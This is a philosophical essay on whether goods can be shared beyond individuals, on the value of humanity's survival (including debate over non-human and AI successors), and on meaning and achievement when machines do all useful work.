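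Still, a thing can be irreplaceable without being good in itself. If nobody spoke Welsh any more, people would lose the experience of sharing its jokes and hymns, and nothing else would give them exactly that. A machine could store every hymn and chat in faultless Welsh with the last speaker, but she probably would not feel that the language was alive. Taylor's fourth step gives people a strong reason to look after their language even if his fifth step fails.

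### Whether every good is good for someone

Value individualists hold that everything good is good because of what it does for individuals. In *The Individualism of Value*, McTaggart (1908) defended a closely related view against Moore, claiming that only conscious beings and their states have value. He added that a being need not know its state is valuable. Theunissen, a more recent philosopher, holds that the value of a flourishing life is most basically its value for the person living it. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that anything valuable has to be valuable to someone at some point, and that groups have no interests apart from those of their members.

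All these views are attractive because a loss seems to require someone who suffers it. If somebody says that a region is poorer without its old dialect, one can ask who is poorer, and "nobody in particular" is not a very good answer.

Keba doubts that Kukathas's argument applies to Taylor, who doesn't believe that a group can enjoy things independently of its members. Taylor claims that some goods are good "for us" and that we can't understand them by studying people one at a time. He imagines two strangers in a stifling train compartment. Each knows that they are both hot and that the other knows this too. When one remarks on the heat and the other agrees, it becomes something they share. In a friendship, the sharing is also part of what makes it good. If a friendship means a great deal to Ann and very little to Bob, Taylor would say it isn't a true friendship.

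Vuille distinguishes two readings of this. On the strong reading, the heat now belongs to the pair instead of to either man, which is absurd, since both men are still hot. On the weak reading, each man is hot and the two also share some complicity. The weak reading makes sense, but it is compatible with value individualism. A friendship between Ann and Bob is good for Ann and good for Bob, although neither could have it without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about cultures. A person can't have a culture alone, but it can still serve the interests of the individuals who share it. So someone can believe that people need one another for the best things in life and still be a value individualist.

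According to the same entry, the legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović goes further and thinks that nations and linguistic or religious groups can have value independent of what they contribute to their members' well-being. Deneulin and Townsend, writing about international development, say that the good life is found in the lives of communities as well as individuals. Their claim could mean that people live well only in communities, which few would deny, or that a community's life can go well in a way that benefits none of its members.

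### Two societies

Two societies have the same number of people, and each person in the first has a counterpart in the second with the same well-being. People in the first society have friends. Nobody in the second does, but music, research and sea air make up for it. For example, friendship might add 4 to each life in the first society and everything else 6, while everything else adds 10 in the second. The difference will not make any later generation better or worse off. Is the first society better?

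Anyone who says yes has to reject the third assumption of Harsanyi's theorem, which was that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good for every person. In place of Harsanyi's weighted sum, they need something like

$$V = \sum_i a_i u_i + G$$

where $G$ is the value of there being friendship, over and above anything it does for the friends.

The extra term has the unwelcome consequence that one society can be better than another even though everyone in it is worse off than their counterpart. Suppose that $G$ is worth 5, that everyone's weight is 1, and that each society has a thousand members. If everyone in the first society becomes worse off by 0.004, its total falls by 4, but it is still better by 1. With a larger $G$, each person's loss could be larger too.

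One could avoid this by using $G$ only to break ties. But then the overall ranking would no longer follow expected utility theory, which was Harsanyi's second assumption. Friendship itself could also never outweigh a scratched finger, which people who value friendship would hardly accept.

Many people still want to say that the society with friendship is better, even when told that everyone in both societies is equally well off. An individualist can explain this by suggesting that they don't really believe the description and keep picturing the friendless people as lonely, because people without friends are usually worse off in every society we know of. Friendship is on Hooker's list of the elements of well-being, and one might doubt that any amount of sea air would make up for having no friends. But if nothing could make up for it, the two societies can't be equal in everyone's well-being,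 and the one with friendship is better for a reason that individualists accept.

Language makes a cleaner test, because fewer people think that sharing one is part of well-being. Suppose everyone in the first society speaks the same living language. In the second, each household has its own language, and machines translate between households so well that no one is ever misunderstood. Each person's life goes exactly as well as her counterpart's. Someone who prefers the first society this time is probably not imagining that people in the second are lonely. But the preference also seems weaker here, and some people will find they have none.

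The same test applies to the town. Compare it with the town of two generations ago, and suppose that illness and feuding took away from the grandparents exactly as much as they gained by relying on one another, so that everybody's score is the same in both. A critic who accepts these scores but still thinks the older town was better has to defend something like $G$. Another critic could argue that the scores are wrong because being needed is good for people. This second argument is easier to make, since it doesn't require a loss that nobody suffers, and evidence about people's lives could count for or against it.

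### The common good in Catholic teaching

In 1965, the Second Vatican Council described the common good as the sum of the social conditions that help people and groups reach their fulfilment. This sounds like a public good, which each person uses for her own purposes. The Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004) went further, stating that people can attain the common good only together, so it is not simply the sum of everyone's particular goods.

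In his encyclical, Leo XIV similarly finds a "plus" in the common good. He also insists that individuals are what matter. These claims are compatible if the "plus" is a participatory good, like a friendship or an orchestra's playing, which is good for the people involved even though it can't be divided into benefits they could have had separately.

On this reading, the encyclical is closer to Marmor than to Jovanović. Leo XIV thinks human beings are made for relationships, so he would probably deny that everyone in the friendless society could flourish as much as people in the other. His view gives the town's critics some support if its residents have lost a good they once shared, but it does not support the idea that a community can flourish while the people in it do not.

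### Ubuntu and Confucian role ethics

Much African philosophy starts from the community. The southern African word *ubuntu* roughly means "humanness", and people often explain it with the saying "a person is a person through other persons". In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz tries to turn this saying into a practical principle. He proposes that an act is right insofar as it promotes harmony between people and wrong insofar as it promotes discord.

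Metz divides harmony into two parts. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue shared projects, and they show solidarity when they care about one another's lives and act on it. An anonymous donor shows solidarity without identifying with anyone, and employees may identify with their firm while caring little about their colleagues. Metz also observes that many Africans think it wrong for a community to settle a dispute by majority vote when it could keep talking until everyone agrees. People have to reach a consensus together, whereas a vote adds up what they each want.

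By this standard, the town does well on one half of harmony and poorly on the other. Its residents get along and may well think of themselves as "we". They also wish one another well, but the machines have left them very few ways to help one another.

African philosophers disagree about how far the community makes the person. Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, argued in a 1984 essay that nobody is born a person in the full sense. People become persons by taking their place in a community and meeting its obligations, and they may do so more or less completely, or fail. He stressed that the "we" in such thinking is a fused whole, not an additive "we" made up of separate individuals. This view directly rejects the outer sum. But if the community makes people persons by degrees, then it has the troubling implication that an infant is less of a person than an elder, and that an outcast may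 never become one. The abandoned baby is a problem for this view, as it was for Kittay's.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti had gone too far. In his view, the community helps a person realise abilities she already has, including the ability to judge the community's own practices and reject them. An elder may deserve more respect than a child, but she is not more of a person. Gyekye cites an Akan proverb that compares a clan to a group of trees. From a distance they look like a single mass, but up close each one stands by itself.

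Gyekye seems to have the stronger argument. If the community makes the person, it is hard to explain how people come to criticise their community, as they often do. Menkiti's defenders reply that he was describing moral achievement and never meant to deny that infants are human beings who matter. That makes his view easier to defend but less radical, because it leaves individuals whose capacities could be added up.

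Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, the American philosophers who developed Confucian role ethics as a reading of the early Confucian texts, hold that a person consists of the roles she lives in relation to particular people, as a daughter, a teacher or a neighbour. Rosemont compares a person to an onion rather than a peach, because removing all the layers leaves no stone. This view is a problem for treating flourishing as a sum over individuals, which requires the individuals to be separate. If being Bob's sister is part of who Ann is, one can't fully describe her life first and then add his.

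On this view, a nurse with no one left to nurse has lost part of herself, not just an opportunity. This may be the strongest objection to the town, but it may overstate the loss. We don't usually think that people lose part of themselves when they retire or outlive their parents. People also take up new roles, and the town's residents could become one another's chess rivals and godparents.

Critics of role ethics ask who decides to leave a cruel husband if a wife is nothing but her roles. A role ethicist can answer that she is also a mother, a sister and a friend, and can judge her marriage from those roles. Early Confucian writers also made criticism part of the roles themselves. The *Classic of Filial Piety* says that a son must protest when his father is about to do wrong. Yet in the *Analects*, Confucius disagrees with people who admire a son for reporting his father's theft of a sheep,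 and says that fathers and sons should cover for each other. That might be worse for the sheep's owner than a morality that paid more attention to individuals.

### Whether shared goods justify sacrificing people

If a community's good can count for more than its members' well-being, someone will eventually ask a member to give up her well-being for it. In the Stanford entry's mild example, a football club wants to field its strongest team, so it is in the club's interest to drop a player who loses form. As a member, he shares that interest, although he would personally much rather play. This isn't sinister, because he can join another club, but the same reasoning becomes sinister when a government tells a dissident that her imprisonment serves the nation's interest and therefore her own.

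Some shared goods can't be created by force. A friendship can't survive if one of the friends is there under orders. Morauta sets out a logical argument that if a participatory good exists only when people take part voluntarily, nobody can have a duty to supply it, since nobody can have a duty to do something voluntarily. But this doesn't always protect people from coercion. Governments have spread languages by punishing schoolchildren for speaking other languages, and those children's grandchildren spoke the new language willingly.

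A different safeguard comes from the idea that people hold some rights jointly. On Joseph Raz's account, a group has a right when its members' interests in some public good together justify imposing a duty on others, though no single member's interest would be enough. In the Stanford entry's example, one pedestrian's safety may not oblige a city with dangerous traffic to build a network of walkways, but the safety of all its pedestrians may. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that a group can't hold such a right against its own members, because each member would then hold a right against herself. Réaume also has in mind rights against outsiders. A linguistic minority may ask the majority for schools and road signs in its language, but may not force its own members to speak it.

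This works only if the group is nothing more than the people in it. A group with its own moral standing, like the ones Jovanović describes, could have claims against its members. In later work, Metz protects members in another way. He holds that human beings have dignity because they are capable of communal relationships, so we should not treat any of them as expendable to promote harmony. He counts the capacity to be cared for as well as the capacity to care, so Kittay's daughter Sesha also has moral status, though perhaps not quite an equal one.

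Individualists who add up well-being also face the problem of the patient killed for her organs, even though every good in that case belongs to an individual. *Separate people have independent value*, which defends adding up, replies that one can care about each person separately. Someone who does will feel torn between two equally worthy lives, whereas he would be indifferent between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. This improves his attitude toward the patient, but it does not rule out killing her. A rule against killing her comes from a view about what people may do to one another, and whether someone is an individualist does not settle whether he holds such a view.

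Quebec is a less violent case. Since 1977 its language law has required most children of French-speaking and immigrant families to attend French-language schools. Taylor has defended the aim of such policies, which is to ensure that future generations include French speakers, and not merely to make French available to those who want it. He adds that a government pursuing this aim must respect fundamental rights, though it may limit lesser freedoms. An individualist can also defend the law, by arguing that each French speaker benefits from having others to speak it with, and that families choosing separately might let the language decline even though most of them want it to last. Neither argument offers much to an immigrant mother who would rather send her son to an English school. But the individualist must at least weigh the law's burden on her and her son against the benefits to everyone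 else, and could be wrong about whether those benefits are large enough.

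## Whether humanity as a whole matters beyond its members

Supporters of Quebec's language law want there to be French speakers in a hundred years, whoever they turn out to be. Many people similarly want there to be human beings long after everyone now alive has died. If the formula for flourishing is right, the only reason to want this is that there would be more good lives to add up. Several philosophers think there are other reasons, though they disagree about whether humanity has a value of its own.

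### Doomsday and infertility

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most would be dismayed, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. Few would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be there to see it, which he takes to show that people care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture to decide whether the collision was bad overall.

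Cancer research is his main example. Researchers now work cheerfully towards cures they don't expect to live to see. But their work would seem pointless if everyone else were going to die soon, because a cure may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly.

The asteroid also kills the people we love, which alone might explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P.D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early in this world, but its people sink into apathy, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up their interest in sex. Scheffler himself assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

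If he is right, we are less selfish than we suppose. Everyone now alive will die before long, and we don't treat that as a crisis. If humanity became infertile, the only difference would be that no new people were born, yet we would see that as a catastrophe. In some respects, then, the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

Scheffler separates this claim about attitudes from a claim about value. Suppose a drug could make the people in James's world believe, falsely, that births had resumed. They would cheer up, but if asked beforehand, most would not think the drug could make their work worthwhile again. They seem to assume that the value of their work depends on there really being future people. Scheffler admits they could be wrong. He doubts that a cancer researcher would be wrong, but is less sure about a historian who gives up a study of Bulgarian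 military history.

One objection is that the despair would come only from disappointed expectations, so people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would accept it as calmly as we accept our own mortality. Scheffler doubts this and suspects that they would never have gained confidence in the first place. Neither side has evidence. Another objection is that people would only be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that the end of humanity would still seem catastrophic if preprogrammed robots cared for the last generation. This reply is more convincing, since it's hard to imagine that good robot care would relieve the despair.

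The dependence is also only partial. Scheffler accepts that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever and that friendship would keep much of its importance. A game of Monopoly might too, since putting up a hotel already served no further purpose. A critic could add that a cancer researcher might move to a hospice and do equally worthwhile work there. If enough such work remained, her life might go as well as before, though she could still be sad that nobody would come after her.

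Humanity will die out eventually anyway. In *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer won't do his homework because the expanding universe will one day break apart. Scheffler has to explain why an end in eighty years should trouble us when an end in billions of years doesn't, and he suggests only that we don't know how to think about such lengths of time. The cancer researcher has a better answer, because a cure that helps people for a million years has done its job. This doesn't help someone who has stopped enjoying novels, but it was never clear that she had a good reason to stop.

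These cases count against treating flourishing as the sum of individual capacities, since the researcher in the infertile world is as skilled as ever. They count less strongly against treating it as the sum of how well individual lives go. Her work depends on future patients, much as a guest's enjoyment of a party depends on the other guests. An individualist about value can therefore say that future people matter both for their own sakes and for what they contribute to lives like hers. Scheffler also thinks that humanity's survival matters to us in its own right, but this is a claim about what people care about. Showing that humanity merits that concern takes a further argument.

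### More lives or a lasting humanity

Billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity never goes extinct. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that the key difference in the case of extinction is that nobody survives them, and describes two main explanations of why this matters. The totalist explanation is that extinction prevents a vast number of good lives. Overall value, on this view, is

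$$V = \sum_t n_t \, u_t$$

where $n_t$ is the number of people in generation $t$ and $u_t$ is their average well-being. Extinction removes every later term from the sum. If the future could contain trillions of people living well, hardly any other loss could compare with this one.

The totalist has to assume that adding a happy person makes the world better. Many people feel that it makes the world neither better nor worse, which John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. The total also doesn't depend on when people live. A hundred generations of ten billion people, each with a well-being of 50, give a total of 50 trillion. So does one generation of a trillion people at 50, with nobody after them. If that single generation had one more such person, the totalist would have to prefer it, although human history would end within a lifetime. The totalist can fairly say that the earth would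 never hold a trillion people at once, but then the only reason to want a long history is that it makes room for more people.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts this with the view that humanity has final value and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. Finneron-Burns reports in *‘Humanity’* that Frick points to humanity's capacities for language, rational thought and moral understanding, its art and science, and its sense of history. The right response to something valuable is often to cherish and protect it, which doesn't require making more of it. Someone who values the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to last but doesn't want a second one. Similarly, Frick can want humanity to last without wanting more people alive at any one time, so he can prefer the hundred generations to the crowded one.

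Finneron-Burns objects that human beings, unlike the Sphinx, die. If Frick means that individual humans are valuable, we could cherish all the existing ones, create no more, and let the species end. If he means that humanity itself is valuable, it makes little sense to say that we needn't want more instances of it, because there is only one. She suggests comparing humanity to a forest, which lasts only if someone keeps replacing the trees.

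The comparison supports Frick's view more than it undermines it. A forester can want enough new trees to keep the forest going without wanting to plant every field in the county. The number of people humanity needs is vague in the same way as the number of trees needed for a forest.

A harder question for Frick is how much people should give up to keep humanity going. If humanity's survival has a value of its own, like friendship in the two societies, an outcome can be better even though the people in it are worse off. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change. If it threatens human survival, existing people might have to accept much lower well-being to reduce the threat. She isn't sure that the value of humanity could outweigh serious suffering. Frick answers that we have reason to preserve a flourishing humanity, not one that "grimly soldiers on". This rules out keeping the species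 alive in misery, but leaves open how large a sacrifice short of misery would be too much.

Frick also imagines a future in which each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that any came before it. The species would survive, and the lives in it might even add up to the same total, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. He seems to count the connections between generations as part of humanity.

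### Projects that generations share

One such connection is work that a generation inherits and passes on. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1978 remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours aren't complete. Knutzen thinks these unfinished endeavours can be a reason against extinction even for someone who sees no value in adding happy people to the world.

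Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing a practice from the value of making progress in it. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can bring it closer. He assumes that art has no such goal. After seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Scheffler's account mostly concerns preserving what we are attached to, so a culture that never changed would satisfy much of it. On Knutzen's view, such a culture would be missing something even if everyone in it lived well.

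Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. If the team wins, the early runners share in the win, even though they died long before the finish. But he thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own leg of the race, when one can simply hope that somebody finishes it.

To show that this isn't a disguised concern for well-being, he supposes that future people will be equally well off whether or not they find a unified theory of the physical forces, and he thinks finding one would still be meaningful. He then raises an objection to his own view. A chain of people might pass lights across the earth to make a beautiful pattern that nobody will ever see and that does nothing for those taking part. This would be pointless, and science might seem just as pointless if it left nobody better off. He replies that scientists, unlike the people with the lights,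 are pursuing something worth having.

That reply is fair, but it makes it harder to accept that well-being would be equal. Understanding has to belong to someone, and Hooker lists important knowledge among the things that are good for the person who has them. If physicists who find the theory are no better off than they would have been without it, something else must have gone worse for them. People who try to imagine the case may not be including that loss.

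Knutzen doesn't think humanity is a being with a value over and above its members. A runner can want her team to win without believing the team matters more than the people in it. But he thinks the value of a history depends on where its projects lead, much as Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on how its years are connected, so adding up the value of separate lives leaves something out.

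Knutzen's view has the odd consequence that this reason against extinction disappears once humanity's projects are finished. Extinction would not be bad in this way if scientists one day understood everything there was to understand and no other project of the kind remained, or if humans had never started such projects. Knutzen accepts this because there may be other reasons against extinction. He also excludes moral goals, such as ensuring that future people have enough to eat, because he thinks they concern how to treat people if they exist and give no reason for them to exist.

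*Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny, 2025) argues that humanity has reasons to survive beyond completing projects it has already begun. Susan Wolf holds that a person's life has meaning when she cares about worthwhile projects and actively engages in them. If humanity's history can be meaningful in the same way, art and moral effort count as well as science, and these pursuits have no end. People would still have art to make after the Sagrada Família was finished, and keeping slavery abolished takes continual work. A species that had never attempted anything worthwhile would also have a reason to survive, so that it could start.

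Masny then compares two histories in which the same number of people, billions in all, complete science. In one it takes them fifty years, and in the other it takes five thousand, with fewer people at a time. Other things being equal, he finds the two histories equally meaningful. If he is right, a longer future matters for meaning much as it does for well-being, because it will probably contain more of it. His view seems right for someone who cares only that people reach the goal together, but someone who values one generation taking up another's unfinished work will find much less of that in the fifty-year history.

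### The stature of the species

Knutzen's best example, science, is also the sort of achievement that makes people proud to be human. A woman who never finished school can feel this pride about the moon landing. Kateb (2011), in *Human Dignity*, allows for it by distinguishing the equal status of individuals relative to one another from the superior stature of humanity relative to other species. Humanity's great achievements are the evidence for that stature. The woman belongs to a species with that stature, whatever she has achieved herself, and she has the same status as an astronaut.

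Finneron-Burns describes a case where the distinction is useful. A virus spreads across the earth and takes away everyone's ability to reason. Human beings survive, but nobody can make music or do science any more. She thinks humanity would have ended. In Kateb's terms, we can say instead that the species had lost what gave it its stature, while each infected person was still owed the same things as before.

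This works only if status doesn't rest on the ability that the virus removed. A critic in Commonweal objects that Kateb seems to base both status and stature on the capacity for self-reflective thought and agency, which makes equal status vulnerable to the argument from unequal capacities. Kateb insists that severely disabled people must be treated as human beings, but the critic finds no support for this in his argument. The objection doesn't affect stature, since a species can be remarkable for what only some of its members do.

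*Human Dignity*, a review of Kateb's book of the same title, suggests that he could have settled for showing that human beings are distinctive rather than superior. Superiority depends on comparison, so humanity would lose its superior stature if something greater appeared, even if humanity itself had not changed.

### The human point of view

Bernard Williams thought that we don't need to be superior to anything. In *The Human Prejudice*, he calls the idea that human beings have absolute importance in the universe "firmly dead or at least well on the way out". Yet people still treat being human as a reason to act. If we hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, that fact alone is enough for us to send help.

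Peter Singer and others call favouring humans just because they are human "speciesism". As *Science and Speciesism* explains, Singer defines it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He compares it to racism and sexism. If being white is no reason to save one woman before another, being human should be no reason to save her before a chimpanzee with as much to lose.

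The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* set out Williams's reply to critics of preferring humans. People who prefer humans mean that humans are more important to us, which is hardly surprising, and not that humans are more important in absolute terms. If the universe has no point of view, there is no test of cosmic importance for us to pass or fail. Williams also denies that the critics have found a better basis for their own preferences. Singer thinks it is worse to kill beings who are aware of themselves and plan for the future. Williams would say that we favour self-awareness just as we favour human beings, and that anyone who claims it is simply better for the world to contain self-aware beings is again appealing to the universe's point of view.

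The notes question this. A critic can judge from an entirely human point of view that a chimpanzee's pain matters as much as a child's, so she doesn't need the universe to agree with her. And if favouring humans is a kind of group loyalty, we still need to know why it is acceptable when loyalty to one's race is not. Williams seems to think that loyalty to those who share our form of life needs no justification. Julian Savulescu has complained that he underestimates the similarity to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Christopher Grau (2016) defends Williams against both complaints in *A Sensible Speciesism?*

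Williams shows that people can put humans first without believing that humans have a special importance in the universe, but he doesn't show that they are right to do so. The burning building example doesn't help much, because we could also choose to save the human because we expect a human to have more to lose than most animals. On his view, people can reasonably want humanity to continue, as they want their families to, even if humanity has no value from any other point of view.

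### Successors that are not human

For a totalist, it doesn't matter in principle what kind of being lives the good lives. Suppose the resources that give one person a life worth 50 could run two conscious machines with lives worth 60 each. Each such replacement would add 70 to the total. Finneron-Burns quotes Derek Shiller as concluding that, if artificial minds would have significantly better lives than ours, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them.

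Other writers include such beings in humanity by definition. Nick Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on earth, and he thinks it might be very desirable for our species to change into something else. The philosopher Toby Ord says his use of the word should cover any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. These could be conscious AI systems or uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers.

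Frick's view is harder to apply. If humanity is valuable because of its capacities for language, morality and art, machines with the same capacities would seem just as valuable. But an admirer of the Sphinx would not let somebody demolish it to build a better one. If we should take the same attitude to humanity, its capacities explain why it is worth preserving, and replacing it with something more capable would not preserve it. That would be a good reason to reject Shiller's exchange, though it doesn't settle how much human beings could change before they had replaced themselves.

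Knutzen describes the progress of science as future human beings carrying the baton, but other beings could presumably carry it further. Whether their work would make human history more meaningful may depend on whether they care about it. On Wolf's account, a project gives a person's life meaning only if she cares about it. If the same holds for shared projects, machines that cared about nothing could complete humanity's work in physics without making human history more meaningful.

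Finneron-Burns uses Williams's ideas to argue that non-human successors would not make up for the loss of humans. It wouldn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots made discoveries, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

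This goes too far. If the standard is what matters to us, most of us would surely rather leave behind a thriving civilisation that remembered us than an empty planet. Scheffler's view is more moderate. He imagines that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of non-human persons will appear on earth. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival. He finds the human future comforting partly because we can imagine being at home in it, like guests who had to leave a party early, and he doubts that the new species would give us that feeling. AI systems trained on human books and conversation might come closer to giving it than the species he imagines, but they could share our language without caring about any of the same things.

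To test his loyalty to humanity, Williams imagined visitors from space who were superior to us but disgusting. If we had to choose between them and humanity, he thought, the only question would be which side we were on. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes his warning that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". Shiller could reply that he doesn't hate anyone and only counts everyone's good equally.

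In *A good exit*, Handfield expects a conflict of this kind towards the end of the species. He argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour bringing the end forward. Our descendants would then have to choose between what they love and what is impartially best. If Shiller is right about artificial minds, people might face that choice long before the species was near its natural end.

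## Meaning and achievement when human work is not needed

Machines could take over all useful work long before anyone had to decide whether they should be our successors. A physicist in that world might still love physics and be good at it, but nobody would need her results. Whether her life would be less meaningful as a result depends on what gives a life meaning.

### What meaning and achievement are

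In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf argues that meaning requires active engagement in worthwhile projects that one cares about. She discusses Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. If they took pity on him and gave him a drug that made him love rolling stones, he would be happy, but Wolf thinks his life would still lack meaning because rolling the stone achieves nothing worthwhile. On Wolf's account, the work of a doctor who saves lives every day but finds it all tedious also adds little meaning to her own life.

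Nozick's experience machine also separates happiness from meaning, because the person inside feels wonderful while doing nothing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick then imagined a "result machine", which produces in the real world any result its user would have produced. A user who wanted to cure a disease would not be deceived, because the disease would really be gone. Nozick still found such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. An AI system that does research on request is fairly close to a result machine.

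The philosopher Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) helps to explain what the user of a result machine misses. For Bradford, an achievement consists of a difficult process and the product it competently causes. "Competently" means roughly that the person understands how her actions bring the product about. If a woman spends a month rebuilding an engine, getting it to run is her achievement. It isn't if she kicks the engine and it happens to start, or if she asks a machine to repair it. The product needn't be worth much in itself. Climbing to a summit is an achievement, even though a helicopter passenger can reach the same place without achieving anything.

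Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn. The child gets sweets for playing and more for winning. While he wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as its particular analytical skill and strategic imagination, and then cheating would defeat his own purpose. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to a practice, because people can get them only by taking part in it or in something very like it. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, which people can get in other ways. When one player wins prize money, there is less for the others, but a brilliant new opening benefits everyone who plays.

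### The argument from being needed

None of these accounts mentions being needed, but the argument that AI would take meaning away usually starts there.

1. Much of the meaning in people's lives comes from making a difference that others need.
2. Someone makes such a difference only if others would have gone without had she not acted.
3. When AI can do every task at least as well as people can, nobody goes without, whether or not any particular person acts.
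4. So nobody makes such a difference any more, and the meaning that came from it is gone.

The second premise looks too strong. Suppose a ward employs ten nurses and needs eight. Any one nurse could stay at home without patients suffering, yet nobody thinks her work is meaningless when she comes in. The premise is more plausible if it applies to the nurses as a group. If three stayed at home, patients would suffer, so each nurse belongs to a group that the patients need. Once machines can run the ward, all ten could leave and no patient would be worse off.

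The first premise depends on how much of life's meaning comes from this source. A cellist who plays Bach alone in her kitchen is engaging with something worthwhile, and a machine that plays better doesn't change the music or her love of it. Other projects are more vulnerable because, on Wolf's view, a project must succeed at least to some degree to give a life meaning. She describes a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when someone else announces the same medical breakthrough a few weeks before he would have reached it. That scientist was unlucky, but a medical researcher in the imagined town would know on her first day that a machine would make the discovery before her.

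The third premise leaves out needs for a particular person. A child may need her father at the school play, and a more attentive spectator wouldn't meet that need. Such needs could remain however much machines improve, as long as people keep wanting one another in this way.

### Achievement gaps

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) make a more precise argument about paid work in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*. Adapting Bradford's account, they list four things that affect how great an achievement is: the value of the output, how far the person caused it through more than luck, how much effort, time and stress it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to disrupt all of these except the last.

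When machines take over the central tasks, the tasks left to people are less valuable. Danaher and Nyholm compare workers who maintain such machines to a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. A robot that assembles cars also breaks the causal connection between the workers and the cars. The work also takes less effort, almost by definition, since saving effort is a main reason for buying the machine. An Uber driver, for example, doesn't have to look for passengers or plan a route. The driver may have to work longer hours to earn a decent wage, but Danaher and Nyholm doubt that such hardship makes the achievement greater.

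Even people who direct the machines may not be able to take full credit for what the machines do. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, did not work out its winning moves, and some of the moves surprised them. They could take credit for building the program, but not, or at least not in the same way, for playing brilliant Go.

Danaher and Nyholm call such losses "achievement gaps", by analogy with the "responsibility gaps" that may open when a machine does harm and no person is to blame. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the idea of a gap rests on several ambiguities. The analogy does seem strained, because a responsibility gap leaves victims with no one to hold to account, whereas patients have no complaint if nobody deserves the credit for their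 cure. If an achievement gap is bad, it must be bad for the people who might have achieved something.

*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) separates two versions of the thesis. The weak version is that automation may produce achievement gaps, and the strong version is that it may leave people with fewer possibilities for achievement on balance. The examples of the robots and the drivers support the weak version well. Whether the strong version is true depends on what new work appears. Photography took a good deal of business from portrait painters, but it also made it possible to be a great photographer. In the town, new kinds of useful work wouldn't make up for the loss in this way, because machines would do them better too.

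Employers could try to make up for lost achievement with more autonomy, better training or a friendlier workplace. Danaher and Nyholm discuss this option but admit that it may sound unconvincing to someone whose whole job is stapling sheets of paper together.

### A life of games

Bernard Suits answered these worries in *The Grasshopper* (1978) by imagining a utopia in which machines instantly meet every need. He argued that playing games would be the only thing left to do there, and concluded that games are the ideal of human existence. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, could most easily get the ball in the hole by carrying it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them she couldn't play golf. In Suits's utopia, even science would become a game. Someone who wanted to discover a law of nature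 could look it up in the computers, but would choose not to, as people choose not to look up the answers to a crossword.

Danaher develops this into a case for a utopia of games in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He accepts that automation may stop people from producing much of what is valuable in the world, but argues that games would still give them difficult things to achieve, skills to master, and friends and rivals to play with. Unlike someone in the experience machine, they would really be doing these things. They could also keep inventing new games, so they need not run out of things to be good at.

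A possible objection to this is Danaher and Nyholm's claim that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Tying one hand behind your back while building a shed, for example, mostly just slows the work. But an obstacle in a game isn't arbitrary in the same way, because without it there would be nothing to win. Danaher and Nyholm also consider Sedol's championships praiseworthy, though neither good nor bad for the world.

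Games therefore preserve achievement in Bradford's sense, and nearly everything that MacIntyre's child could come to love about chess. They also preserve one way of being needed. A football team without a goalkeeper will probably lose, and if the rules exclude machines, no machine can take her place. But the team needs her only because its members have decided to play football, and if they all went swimming instead, nobody would be worse off. A small boy who helps carry the shopping is proud until he realises that his father could have managed without him, whereas an adult in Suits's utopia would know from the start that others could manage without her help.

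On Wolf's account, games can give meaning only if playing them well is worthwhile. Hurka argues in *Games and the Good* (2006) that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself, and better if the goal is also good. If he is right, a hard-won cure for a disease is worth more than a hard-won game of chess, and people in the utopia could achieve only the second.

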